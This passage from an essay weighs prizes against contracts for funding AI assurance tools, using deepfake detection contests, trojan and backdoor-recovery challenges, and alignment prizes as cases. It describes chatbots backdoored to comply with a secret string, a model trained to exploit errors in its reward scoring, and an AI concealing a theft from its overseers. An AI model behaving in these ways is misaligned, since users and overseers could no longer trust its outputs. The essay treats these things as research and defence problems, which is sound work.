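Sponsors can put some of these qualities into the rules, as DARPA did when it gave every finalist in the AI Cyber Challenge the same computing budget. Others are harder to score. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) points out that passing a coding benchmark doesn't show how easy the code is to maintain or how much work it leaves for developers. Test data can also contain accidental clues, and Hardt (2025) warns in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that researchers may end up building models that exploit them. If only the synthetic recordings in a contest have a faint hum, a detector can win by picking up the hum, but it will miss synthetic calls outside the contest that lack it.

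A complicated winner can still be usable. After a contest to forecast disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, the US weather and oceans agency NOAA worked with one of the winners to build a combination of the top two models into its own geomagnetic model, according to DrivenData's *Life beyond the leaderboard*. A combination of the top solutions had cut the error to 30% below that of the agency's benchmark model. That is a much larger gain than Netflix could expect from its final winner, which combined hundreds of models and would have been harder to run.

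Retesting a winner on fresh items won't reveal this kind of failure, because the winner is good at what the contest scored. If Goodhart's law is the main problem, we would expect sponsors to often adopt a simpler entry or only part of the winning one, and winners to be expensive to run or hard for others to modify. We would also expect teams to improve on a quality they used to neglect once a contest starts to score it. Winners that went into service largely unchanged would be evidence against this explanation.

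### Nobody has to stay after the award

The behavior of the leading Netflix Prize teams gives some support to Delaney's complaint about secrecy and duplicated work. *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, 2009) describes how the top team had been saving its best entry "for a rainy day" and submitted it only when the fifth- and sixth-place teams merged and jumped to second. Before the new score appeared, two other rivals had also joined forces and drawn level.

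But entrants in the same contest also shared a good deal. One of them, Simon Funk, published a practical method of matrix factorization on a blog, which Amatriain calls one of the most interesting findings of the whole prize. Rivals who merged also pooled their methods, if only because each hoped to win. In Parameter Golf, OpenAI found that strong ideas spread quickly and that other entrants refined them. Duplicated work is not always wasted either, since the final Netflix entry was accurate because it combined models that people had developed independently. How much harm secrecy does therefore depends a lot on the rules and on when teams have to publish. If outsiders first see the code after the award, the team has less reason to answer their questions than it had during the contest.

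Maintenance is the more serious difficulty. After the deadline, work on the entry can no longer win the prize, so fixing faults earns the team nothing unless someone has agreed to pay for it. If keeping a voice detector up to date with new voice generators took half an engineer's time, or £50,000 a year, a team that won £200,000 would spend the whole prize in four years, even if the entry had cost nothing to build. The students on the team will probably have graduated by then, and the organiser may have shut down the computing services the system was built to run on.

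Some winners will keep developing their tools anyway, because they sell them, use them in their own research or care about their reputation. In other cases the sponsor does the work, as Netflix did when it rebuilt the two algorithms for its own data. A prize doesn't guarantee that either the winner or the sponsor will do this.

If winning tools usually fail for lack of maintenance, they should work well on the day of the award and then decline. Updates would stop within months, users' reports would go unanswered, and a tool's rank in the contest would have little effect on how long it lasted. Tools whose makers had customers or a paid contract would last longer. But grants run out too, and a researcher whose funding has ended has no more reason to fix old code than a prizewinner does. Finding many abandoned winners would therefore show that somebody has to pay for maintenance. Showing that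 prizes are worse than grants in this respect would require comparing the winners with grant-funded tools of the same age.

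## The case that a prize works only with a buyer behind it

On the third view, a prize can find a good method, but the tool goes into use only if a customer pays for it after the award, so a sponsor should find the customer first and run the contest as one stage of a purchase. Mayhem fits this pattern, since the US Defense Department paid for the contest and then for the product. The Netflix Prize fits less neatly. Netflix was both sponsor and customer but never used the final winning program. However, it had a service to run, so its engineers rebuilt two algorithms from an earlier entry.

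The word "only" is probably too strong, because volunteers maintain plenty of open-source software that nobody buys. But there is also an economic argument for having a buyer, which is that the prospect of a contract can give competitors a better incentive than a cash prize.

### Why a contract can be a cheaper reward than cash

Che, Iossa and Rey (2021), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, model a buyer who wants a new product invented and then supplied at low cost. An innovator's research effort makes a valuable idea more likely, but the buyer can't observe that effort. Everyone then sees what the idea is worth. Several firms, including the innovator, could supply the product, and each knows only its own cost. The buyer can reward the innovator with cash, an advantage in the competition for the follow-on contract, or both.

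A buyer that knows every firm's costs should give the contract to the cheapest supplier and reward the innovator in cash. When costs are private, the buyer has to cap prices and loses some worthwhile purchases as a result, which makes the contract useful as a reward for the innovator.

Suppose a monitor for a hospital's AI is worth £700,000 to the hospital, and only its inventor can supply it, at a cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between nothing and £1 million. If the hospital offers a price *p*, the inventor accepts whenever its cost is below *p*. The hospital's expected gain is (700,000 − *p*) × *p*/1,000,000, which is highest at £350,000. Raising the offer to £385,000 costs the hospital about £1,200 on average and gives the inventor about £12,900 in extra expected profit. This is cheaper for the hospital than a £12,900 cash bonus because the inventor also agrees to some sales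 it would have refused at £350,000.

This advantage shrinks as the price rises. Once the hospital offers the full £700,000, giving the inventor another pound of profit costs the hospital a pound, just as cash would. This leads to the main result of Che and colleagues, which is that the buyer should first favour the innovator in the follow-on contract, and add cash only if the idea is so valuable that this isn't enough. If the idea is poor, the buyer should put the innovator at a disadvantage in that contract, because profit on poor ideas would reward low effort.

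The numerical example has two firms, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each firm's ceiling is the highest cost at which it could still win the contract.

| Value of the idea | Rival's cost ceiling | Innovator's cost ceiling | Cash prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 | No |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.46 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.95 | Yes |

At a value of 0.70, an innovator with a supply cost of 0.30 would beat a rival with a cost of 0.25. The innovator receives cash only if the value is above about 0.92. Chile and South Korea already use a version of this, giving a firm that proposed the project extra points in the tender. Che and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which such preferences had a positive effect.

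The model fits AI assurance badly. It assumes a single buyer, but hundreds of banks might want the same voice detector. It treats supply as one job with one cost, although a detector needs updating for years. It also leaves out early payments, which a team that can't afford to do the research would need. And because it assumes there is a buyer, it can't show that prizes without buyers fail.

The most doubtful assumption is that everyone can verify what the idea is worth. That is reasonable for the speed of a medical test, but not for a test of fairness. Che and colleagues also analyse the case where the buyer can't write the value into a contract. The buyer should still promise to favour the innovator if it goes ahead with the idea. This promise motivates effort because the buyer will go ahead only if the idea is good. This works if the buyer can recognise a good product and wants one. An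 AI company buying a test of its own model might recognise the better test but choose the more lenient one.

### From problem statement to purchase

One way the US Defense Department can link a contest to a purchase is to offer a contract as the prize, but this takes a lot of approvals. Under the U.S. Code, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must approve any competition that awards more than $1 million in cash, and the department must notify Congress of any resulting contract worth over $10 million. DFARS PGI's *Other competitive procedures*, guidance for the department's purchasing staff, requires the same under secretary's approval for a contract above $10,000 that results from a prize competition. Almost any assurance tool with a year of support would cost more than that. The authority to run a competition can also expire, as it did at the end of 2025 for the one Congress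 ordered on detecting and watermarking AI-generated content.

The other way is a prototype agreement, under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. The department selects firms by competition and pays them to build prototypes. It can then give a successful firm a production contract without a new competition, even if the original call did not mention one. The contract may cover work to "produce, sustain, or otherwise implement" the result, so it can pay for maintenance. This is challenge-based procurement with push funding, since firms receive money while they build.

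A military hospital that wanted a monitor for its diagnostic AI could proceed as follows:

1. The hospital names the staff who will use the monitor and the budget that will pay for it.
2. It publishes the problem, a minimum standard and the largest yearly cost it could afford.
3. Purchasing staff choose several firms by competition and sign prototype agreements with them.
4. The firms run their prototypes on the hospital's own records, and staff check the alerts.
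5. An official confirms in writing that a prototype succeeded, which DAU, the Pentagon's training body for purchasing staff, lists as a requirement.
6. The hospital signs a follow-on contract that covers supply, updates and support.

The fourth step does the most to prevent a demonstration tuned to the benchmark. The first is probably the easiest to skip, but if nobody has set money aside, a successful prototype has to wait for the next budget, and a small firm may not survive that long.

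Britain's staged research contracts do not cover buying the finished product. Under Contracts for Innovation, formerly the Small Business Research Initiative, a public body typically pays several companies for feasibility studies and then pays the most promising to build prototypes. The companies normally keep their intellectual property, but a department that wants to buy the finished product usually has to hold another competition, which the developer may lose. The Procurement Act 2023 lets British authorities design a single procedure that runs from research to purchase. The European Union has a similar procedure, the Innovation Partnership, which Che and colleagues describe as a way to buy research and large-scale production together. EU law limits it to products not yet on the market.

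### The terms of an advance market commitment

When no customer is ready to sign a contract but many might buy later, a funder can offer an advance market commitment. This needs a specification, a price, a quantity and an arbiter to decide whether a product qualifies. Delaney's proposal for devices that restrict data centres to running existing models mentions "a set number" of devices but does not specify the number, the price or the arbiter.

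A specification that only capped the data leaving each rack of chips would be too weak. Under a cap of 10 megabytes a second, compressing a trillion-parameter model's updates a hundredfold would cut the time to send one from 28 hours to 17 minutes. The funder should instead specify the result, such as a device that makes training 1,000 times slower, slows ordinary use by no more than 5% and resists tampering. The basic idea looks workable, since *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which bandwidth limits separated training from ordinary use, and mentions a working prototype by the hardware developer Amodo.

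Suppose that data-centre operators pay $5,000 per device and the fund adds $15,000, for up to 10,000 devices. The fund then needs $150 million. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that a related technology, optical taps that copy a data centre's internal traffic for inspection, would add 0.2% to 1.5% of the centre's total cost. That is $20 million to $150 million for a $10 billion data centre, so at those costs the whole fund might equip between one and seven centres.

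The arbiter would have to pay skilled teams to try to train a model despite the device. It would also have to be independent of the fund, because the fund saves money whenever a product fails. If the devices are meant to support an agreement between the United States and China, both governments would have to trust the arbiter's verdict.

The operator's $5,000 is the hardest part, because few operators would pay for a device that restricts their own data centre unless a law or treaty required it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the AI Futures Project's proposal for such a treaty, under which the two countries would move their chips to licensed sites open to each other's auditors. Until they sign a similar agreement, a manufacturer has to gamble that they will. If development costs $30 million and each of the 10,000 devices earns $10,000 in profit, the manufacturer can expect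 to break even only if it puts the chance of an agreement at 30% or more.

The funder could remove that gamble by buying the devices itself and storing them. Governments could then install them soon after an agreement, but nobody would use them until then. Interest in such an agreement is growing. According to IFP, a US think tank, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP itself recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. Neither is an order for hardware, though both might make a manufacturer think an agreement is more likely.

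### Who buys assurance tools

In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple see demand for verification among AI developers, data-centre providers and their customers, and describe the available technology as meagre. But an organisation can want proof without having a budget for it, and each kind of buyer would favour a different tool.

Developers have the clearest reason to pay for tools that protect their own products. *AViD Workshop 2026* gives the example of verifiable inference, which lets a developer prove that an output came from a particular model. This helps guard against tampering and disloyal staff. Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype. A tool that exposes embarrassing faults is harder to sell to developers, who may prefer to look for those faults privately.

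The organisations that use AI often bear the losses when it fails. A bank can compare the price of a voice detector with the fraud it prevents, so it could be a good customer. An employer may hesitate to buy a bias test, because a test that finds a problem also creates evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court.

Auditors might buy tools that save them time and can be used with many clients, but they have to defend their results, so they will probably prefer a familiar method to a better one that just won a contest. Insurers would pay for a test that predicted claims, but proving that it did would take several years of claims data from customers who had used it, which the maker of a new tool can't supply. Regulators need few copies of any tool, and their power to impose requirements on others matters more than their own purchases.

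Laws can create customers for assurance tools, but not necessarily for good ones. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring software to have an independent bias audit from the past year and to publish a summary. This creates work for auditors, but the law sets no pass mark, and the required calculation mainly compares how often the software selects people from different groups, which can be done in a spreadsheet. Employers therefore have little reason to pay for a more thorough test. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess high-risk systems before selling them, but for most of the listed uses, including hiring, a company can do the assessment itself. Rules like these create demand for evidence of compliance, but they create demand for accurate tools only if a regulator, a court or a customer checks how good that evidence is.

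### Wrong specifications, incumbents and missing customers

A buyer can commit to the wrong product, and the devices for data centres may be an example. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only how much computing goes to training and how much to running models would not be enough to prevent covert development. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* questions whether an agreement has to wait for new devices, and proposes placing human inspectors inside AI companies. If either is right, a promise to buy 10,000 devices could tie up $150 million that would have been better spent elsewhere. The funder could risk less by committing to 500 devices first, but a smaller order gives manufacturers less reason to invest. A cash prize for one working prototype would lose less money if the device turned out to be the wrong product.

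Large buyers also tend to favour suppliers they know, which have the necessary security approvals and support staff. This could undo one of the main advantages of a prize, that outsiders can win. US law on prototype agreements partly counters this preference by normally requiring firms to raise a third of the cost from outside the federal government unless small or non-traditional suppliers play a significant part in the project. But once a newcomer wins a follow-on contract without a new competition, it becomes the incumbent. Che and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the innovator may discourage rivals when bidding is expensive, and that corrupt officials could abuse their discretion. An open-source licence would help because the buyer could hire another firm to maintain the tool.

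Some useful tools have no obvious buyer. Suppose that a public test for hijacked agents is worth £2,000 a year to each of 200 companies and costs £50,000 a year to maintain. The total benefit is £400,000, eight times the cost, but no company would pay £50,000 for something worth £2,000 to it, and each would rather let the others pay. Selling access might cover the cost, but it would shut out researchers and small firms and prevent outsiders from checking the test. A foundation or regulator could pay the £50,000 on everyone's behalf, but because it wouldn't use the test itself, it would have to ask the companies whether the test still finds real faults.

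## Whether a contest's winning condition can match what users need

The three positions differ first on the winning condition, the rule that decides who gets the money. Supporters of prizes assume that a sponsor can write down what users need and score it. Sceptics expect teams to satisfy the rule without meeting the need. People who want a buyer in place expect the buyer to notice when that happens. How hard the rule is to write depends mostly on the task. A computer can score a deepfake detector exactly. An organiser who has hidden a behaviour in a model knows the right answer, though deciding whether an entry matches it can take some judgement. A proposal for making future AI systems safe can't be checked against a known answer, so experts have to judge its quality.

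### Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge

In late 2019 Facebook opened a $1 million contest for software that spots deepfakes, videos that AI has altered or generated to show something that never happened. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company commissioned footage of 3,426 paid actors who agreed to have their faces altered. It then swapped faces by several methods to make more than 100,000 fake clips of ten seconds each. The public leaderboard used 4,000 clips of people who did not appear in the training data. The final ranking used 10,000 clips that competitors never saw, half of them similar to the training clips and half taken from the internet. The organisers ran each final entry themselves on a single graphics processor, with a limit of 90 hours, or about 32 seconds per clip.

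Each entry gave every clip a probability of being fake. The organisers ranked entries by log loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the entry gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.693. A detector that puts 99% on the wrong answer scores 4.6 for that clip, so the rule penalises overconfidence. The contest drew 2,114 teams, and about 40% of the submissions scored worse than answering 50% every time would have.

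| Final place | Team | Log loss on contest-style clips | Log loss on internet clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selim Seferbekov | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| 2 | WM | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| 3 | NTechLab | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| 4 | Eighteen Years Old | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| 5 | The Medics | 0.216 | 0.662 |

Scores on clips from the internet decided the order of the top five. Seferbekov came first on those clips but only fourth of the five on contest-style clips. NTechLab was best on contest-style clips but did worse on internet clips than a program that always answers 50%. The margins were small, though, and *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* (2023) points out that removing a few fakes or adding slightly more blur could have reordered the top five.

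Facebook reported that the best accuracy on the public leaderboard was about 83%, and that Seferbekov's accuracy on the hidden set was about 65%. That gap is far bigger than the percentage point or less that leading entries typically lose in Kaggle contests. Overfitting to the leaderboard is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the entries still did well on new clips of the familiar kind and struggled with a kind of clip that the leaderboard did not contain.

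Log loss also makes the detectors look worse than they were. On internet clips, the best models had an AUC of 0.734, which means they scored a random fake higher than a random genuine clip 73% of the time (chance is 50%). Their scores were informative but overconfident, so a user who recalibrated them would find the detectors more useful than the ranking suggests.

### Why a 90% detector can be wrong 11 times out of 12

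Half of the clips in the test sets were fake. Dolhansky and colleagues note that in real traffic there may be less than one fake for every million genuine videos. At that rate, a detector's alarm would be far less likely to be correct than it was in the test sets.

Suppose that a detector is right on 90% of fakes and on 90% of genuine videos, and that 1% of videos are fake. Among 10,000 videos it flags 90 of the 100 fakes, but also 990 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms are correct, so its precision is about 8%. In general,

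precision = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

where *π* is the share of videos that are fake, *s* the share of fakes that the detector catches, and *f* the share of genuine videos that it flags by mistake. If half of the videos are fake, as in the contest, the same detector has a precision of 90%. To make even half of its alarms correct when 1% are fake, the developer would have to cut *f* from 10% to 0.9% without missing any more fakes.

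The same formula applies to the winner's results on internet clips, assuming half of those clips were fake. At a setting that caught 90% of the fakes, 54% of its alarms were correct. If only 1% of videos were fake, that would fall to about 1%, no better than picking videos at random. At a much stricter setting, which caught only 10% of the fakes, 98% of its alarms were correct, which would fall to about a third if 1% of videos were fake. A platform could have used the strict setting to find a few fakes for human review, but not to find most of them.

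Whether low precision matters depends on what the user does with flagged videos. A precision of 8% would be disastrous for a platform that deleted them automatically. A review team could accept it, because 1 in 12 of the videos it reviewed would be fake, instead of 1 in 100 without the detector. A fact-checker who receives only videos that someone already suspects may see as many fakes as genuine ones, in which case the even split in the contest's test is about right.

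Facebook's researchers defined a weighted precision to account for the rarity of fakes in real traffic. The formula is TP / (TP + *α*FP), where TP is the number of fakes caught, FP the number of false alarms, and *α* how many times rarer fakes are in real traffic than in the test. They still ranked the entries by log loss, because weighted precision can be very small and noisy. Suppose *α* is 100 and two detectors each catch 2,000 fakes, but on 5,000 genuine clips one raises 5 false alarms and the other 10. Their weighted precisions are 80% and 67%, a difference of 13 points that rests on five clips. This was a good reason to use log loss, but it meant the prize went to the best all-round classifier, which may not have been the best tool for a platform.

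### Fakes keep changing after the award

A winning detector also has to detect fakes made by methods that did not exist at the time of the contest. In a later contest, DFGC 2022, some teams made fakes and others tried to detect them. *DFGC 2022* (2022) reports that most detectors missed fakes more often than they flagged genuine material, and often missed types of fake that were new to them.

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected recordings that social media users and visitors to a free detection site had flagged as suspicious in 2024. Of the three open-source video detectors they tested, the best, GenConViT, had averaged an AUC of 0.96 on four older datasets, including one from Facebook. On the 2024 videos it scored 0.63, and the other two performed at chance. The best of six commercial video detectors classified 78% of the videos correctly, and the best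 commercial image detector classified 82% of the images correctly.

These tests are harder than ordinary use in one respect: they lack easy fakes, because people mostly sent the site things they could not judge themselves. The age of the training data also seems to matter. After further training on part of the new collection, GenConViT's AUC rose to 0.82 and its accuracy to 75%, close to the best commercial product. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) likewise found that simple open detectors can come close to the commercial ones on images. If recent examples matter this much, a contest that gives every entrant the same training set rewards clever methods, while users mainly need someone to keep collecting new fakes.

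The results from 2026 are no better. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one detector's accuracy fell from 99% on a laboratory dataset to 69% on clips from social media. Ordinary editing causes some of the errors. Another detector's accuracy fell from 99.8% on clean laboratory clips to 65.8% after the researchers added watermarks. Facebook had foreseen this problem and put text, stickers and face filters on about 30% of its contest's test clips, so a sponsor can write this particular need into the rules.

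In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on videos of people speaking in public, made by seven recent video generators. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 44% to 70%, compared with 76% to 94% on another dataset of altered faces. However, all nine were trained on a 2019 dataset of face swaps, while the new videos were entirely synthetic. The study is therefore better evidence of how quickly detectors go out of date than of how well one trained on recent data would perform. People are not a reliable fallback either, as those in the same study recognised 53% of the fakes and 76% of the genuine videos.

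A contest can also test detectors on the wrong kind of fake. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, sorted 389 papers on detection methods by the threat they addressed, and found that 71% dealt with videos of public figures. The harm has mostly come from fake intimate images made by people who know the victim, and from phone scams with cloned voices. Raza counts Facebook's contest as part of the problem, which is a little unfair to the organisers, who filmed ordinary people in everyday settings because they had attacks on private individuals in mind. Raza's complaint about how researchers test detectors does apply to the contest, though, because it scored finished video clips, and a victim of a phone scam needs a warning within seconds, during the call.

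The organisers could therefore match users' needs on running time, unfamiliar faces and edited footage, and could have come closer on the share of fakes. They could not have tested entries in 2020 on the generators of 2026, and no single ranking can show how a detector will perform on generators built after the test.

### Faults that the organiser planted

Contests on hidden behaviours seem to give entrants a fixed target. The organiser trains a model to do something unusual when its input contains a particular trigger, and entrants must find the trigger. Security researchers call such a model backdoored or trojaned. An attacker could create the same kind of behaviour by tampering with a model's training data.

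The Trojan Detection Challenge began in 2022 with image classifiers. Teams received a large set of small models and had to tell the normal ones from the trojaned ones. The 2023 edition moved to language models. Teams received the harmful texts that the organisers had taught a model to produce, and had to find the inputs that triggered them. The score combined how reliably a team's inputs produced the texts with how closely those inputs resembled the planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues, who reviewed the contest in 2024, report that teams could find inputs that produced the text almost every time. However, they also report that these inputs scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for resemblance to the planted triggers, roughly what random sentences of the right kind would score.

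A company that wants to know whether an attacker can make its model misbehave cares about every input that causes misbehavior, whether or not someone planted it. The teams succeeded by that standard. But a company checking whether someone tampered with its model needs the planted trigger, because untampered models can also misbehave on some inputs. These companies need different winning conditions, so a sponsor has to decide which of them the contest is for.

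Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe a related contest whose organisers had planted backdoors in chatbots. When a user adds a secret string to any request, the model complies even if it would normally refuse. The organisers released the models afterwards so that other researchers could test new detection methods on them. The models from such a contest can remain useful even if nobody maintains the winning method.

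The $50,000 contest by Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel shows how entrants go wrong. About 100 entrants got a small warm-up model to run at home and three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model that most of them could reach only through a slow online service with a daily quota. About 15 people solved the warm-up, where the first 15 digits of pi made the model spell out the golden ratio in words. Three people solved one of the DeepSeek models, and nobody solved the other two.

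Adam Kruger was certain of having solved all of Jane Street's Dormant LLM Challenge, and another entrant sent congratulations on a complete solution, but Kruger had every model wrong, according to the answers Jane Street later published. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) describes six weeks of work, more than 5,000 recorded tests and rented clusters of graphics processors. One of the supposed triggers was the date October 2025, which made the first model repeat "I hate you" on request when it otherwise refused. That behaviour came from chatbots' ordinary tendency to play along with a role. Kruger had dismissed the real clue, a cluster of dots and capital Os, as noise.

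A second team was more cautious but also misidentified a model's planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a search for strings that made each model repeat a certain word endlessly. The team checked that the strings it found for one model's word did not work as well on another model, and that it could find no reliable ones for the original DeepSeek-V3. These controls were sensible, but the team settled on the word "ODE" for the first model, whose planted behaviour was a simulation of the Game of Life.

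Planted triggers suit prizes because the organiser of such a contest can expose these mistakes in minutes. A judge types in the proposed trigger and compares the proposed behaviour with the one on file. Entrants don't have to trust the organiser to leave the answer unchanged. In *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, the company running the contest published a cryptographic commitment to its answer before the launch. This is a short code computed from the answer, which reveals nothing about it but would no longer match if the company changed the answer later.

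The answer key doesn't always clearly separate right answers from wrong ones, though. According to tushard, Jane Street found that the warm-up model often responded to any mention of pi. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an entrant who later found the Game of Life trigger describes losing a lot of time because so many prompts worked that none of them looked like the right one. An organiser has to decide in advance how close an answer must be to the intended trigger to count.

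It is much less clear whether a winning method would find faults nobody planted. The entrant found the Game of Life trigger by subtracting the original DeepSeek-V3's weights from those of the altered model and looking at which words the difference corresponded to. The organisers had changed only part of the network, so the difference was easy to isolate. A fault that arises in ordinary training is mixed in with everything else the model learned, and there is usually no copy of the model that lacks only the fault.

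Entrants also knew that every model had something to find. An auditor doesn't know whether a model has a hidden fault, and when faults are rare, most alarms can be false, as with the deepfake detector. If 1 model in 100 has a hidden fault, and a method flags 90% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones, 11 of every 12 alarms are false. Kruger's submission suggests that false alarms would be common. A contest can test for them by including untouched models, as the Trojan Detection Challenge did. The $51.2K contest has five decoys among its seven models.

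Finally, an ordinary fault may have no trigger. A model that flatters its users, for example, does so in thousands of situations, to different degrees, and people disagree about when politeness becomes flattery. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues think that even research on deliberate tampering is poorly matched to the threats that matter.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* comes closer to the ordinary case. The researchers taught a model about errors in the system that scores its answers, trained it to exploit some of them, and checked that it went on to exploit others. They then asked four teams who did not know the model's objective to investigate, and three found it. The exercise offered no prize money, but a sponsor could copy the design. Such a contest would still test for a fault that somebody chose, but the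 fault would show up across many situations, as a natural one would.

### Ideas that only judges can assess

The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 combined an exact score with reviewers' judgement. Its organisers wanted tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, because developers tend to assume that a bigger model will fix most faults. They could measure the decline by running models of several sizes, and reviewers then judged how important and surprising each task was. The prize pool was $250,000, but no entry met the standard for a first or second prize, and the organisers awarded only eleven third prizes of $5,000 each.

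Google researchers then ran the eleven winning tasks on larger models. Performance kept falling on only four, and on six it fell and then recovered. The winners had met a measurable condition, but most of the findings did not hold for larger models. Some of the datasets still proved useful. One called Memo Trap asks a model to end a famous saying with an unexpected word, and researchers have since used it to test whether models follow instructions or repeat what they have memorised.

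Nearly everything in the prize for eliciting latent knowledge depended on the judges. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran the prize in early 2022. The central example was an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, people watching will see nothing wrong, but the AI may know that the diamond is gone. ARC wanted a way to train the AI to report what it knows, even though people can only reward it for answers that look right to them.

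ARC offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a promising strategy, and its researchers judged each proposal by trying to describe a case in which it would fail. This is a clever compromise, since experts can agree that a counterexample breaks a proposal even if they can't agree on what a solution would look like. ARC received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, with 32 prizes of up to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. It also published counterexamples to the main winning approaches, so it was paying for ideas it already expected to fail.

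Later work drew more on the problem than on the winning answers. ARC moved on to mathematical methods for explaining a model's behaviour. Redwood Research, another non-profit, built datasets for detecting when an AI has tampered with the measurements people rely on, which is a testable version of the diamond problem. A prize that makes a problem well known may do more good than any of the entries, but this one would have disappointed a sponsor who wanted a tool.

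The AI Alignment Awards, which ran from 2022 to 2023, offered up to $100,000 for progress on either of two problems. One was that a trained system may pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and the other was how to build a useful agent that does not interfere with its own shutdown. Expert judges read the essays. The philosopher Elliott Thornley won a prize for work on the shutdown problem and then proposed a solution. In 2024, he and colleagues published experiments in which they trained simple agents in small grid worlds to be indifferent to how long they ran. The award therefore went to early research that has led to experiments but not to a product.

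Panels have a version of the benchmark problem too. Delaney warns that entrants may learn what the judges like and try to look good to them. Judging also takes scarce time. If ARC's researchers spent two hours on each of the 197 proposals, the judging took almost ten weeks of full-time work for one person. People who can't tell what would win may also stop trying. After the AI Alignment Prize, an earlier essay contest, some readers said the winning entries looked too polished to compete with, or came from researchers who already worked on the subject full time.

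Retroactive awards spare funders from having to predict what a good answer will look like. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction and shutdown, made two rounds of them in 2026, worth $27,000 and then $48,000. These awards are too recent to have led to much further work. If the fund continues, researchers will start to guess from earlier winners what the fund rewards, and its awards could slowly turn into an inducement prize with an unwritten winning condition.

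### What a better winning condition costs

The most common remedy is to test entries on fresh hidden data. In a 2026 deepfake contest, the organisers released the test set 24 hours before the deadline and allowed one submission. They then ran the leading entries on a second set that no entrant had seen. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports no major change in the ranking. This is good evidence that nobody had tuned an entry to the first set, but weaker evidence of how the entries would perform in real use, because the organisers supplied both sets.

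Collecting the test data after the deadline goes further. Andy Konwinski did this in a contest for AI programmers, which promised $1 million to the first open-source system to pass 90%. He closed entries from 616 teams in March 2025 and promised to name the first winners on 11 June (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). A deepfake contest with the same rule could test entries on three months of new fakes. The teams would have to wait for their money, and somebody would have to label the new material, which is hard work. When Chandra and colleagues rechecked a sample of their labels, the reviewers disagreed on 7% of videos and 9% of images.

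Adding metrics is cheaper, but it needs a bigger test. If a detector wrongly flags 1 genuine clip in 1,000, a sponsor needs about 25,000 genuine clips to see 25 false alarms, enough to measure the rate to within roughly 20%. Facebook's final set had 5,000 genuine clips. The sponsor also has to decide how many missed fakes are as bad as one false alarm, and a platform and a fact-checker would answer differently. The sponsor could publish both results and give two prizes. If teams can submit repeatedly, though, they learn more about the test from every extra number on the leaderboard.

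Cost limits are easy to enforce but have no effect if they are loose. Facebook allowed 32 seconds per clip, and most entries needed about 3.6. At 3.6 seconds per clip, a platform that checked a million ten-second clips a day would need 1,000 hours of processor time, or $2,000 a day at $2 an hour. A small fact-checking charity could afford to check a few thousand clips. A limit works best if the sponsor copies it from the budget of a named user, though it may exclude an accurate but expensive method that would have become affordable a year later.

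A panel of users can judge qualities that are hard to measure, such as whether a detector explains its alarms well enough for a journalist to publish. If 20 fact-checkers each spent two days with the finalists' tools at £300 a day, the panel would cost £12,000. That is small compared with a $1 million prize, but 20 people are too few to separate similar tools. If two tools were equally good, the panel would still split 12 to 8 or wider about half the time. A panel is therefore better at rejecting tools that nobody can work with than at choosing between the best two.

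Staged criteria spread the prize money over several tests. *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes awards that ARC Prize, an AI reasoning contest unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, made to open-source entries before its final. For an assurance tool, the later stages matter more. A sponsor with £500,000 could pay £200,000 at the ranking and £100,000 after each of three retests, six months apart, on fakes from new generators. Winners would have to keep their detectors up to date for 18 months to collect the full amount. The sponsor would have to pay to collect and label three more test sets, and keep staff on the contest long after the publicity had faded. Repeated retests make the sponsor act much like a customer, but they are the only one of these remedies that checks whether a detector keeps up with new fakes.

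## The AI Cyber Challenge, from contest to use

The AI Cyber Challenge is the easiest contest in this field to follow from its design to what its winners did afterwards. It produced AI that secures ordinary software, so it bears on tools for checking AI only by analogy. The analogy is closest after the award, once the sponsor switches off its computers and the makers of any winning tool need somebody to run it, update it and pay for it.

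### Turning maintainers' work into points

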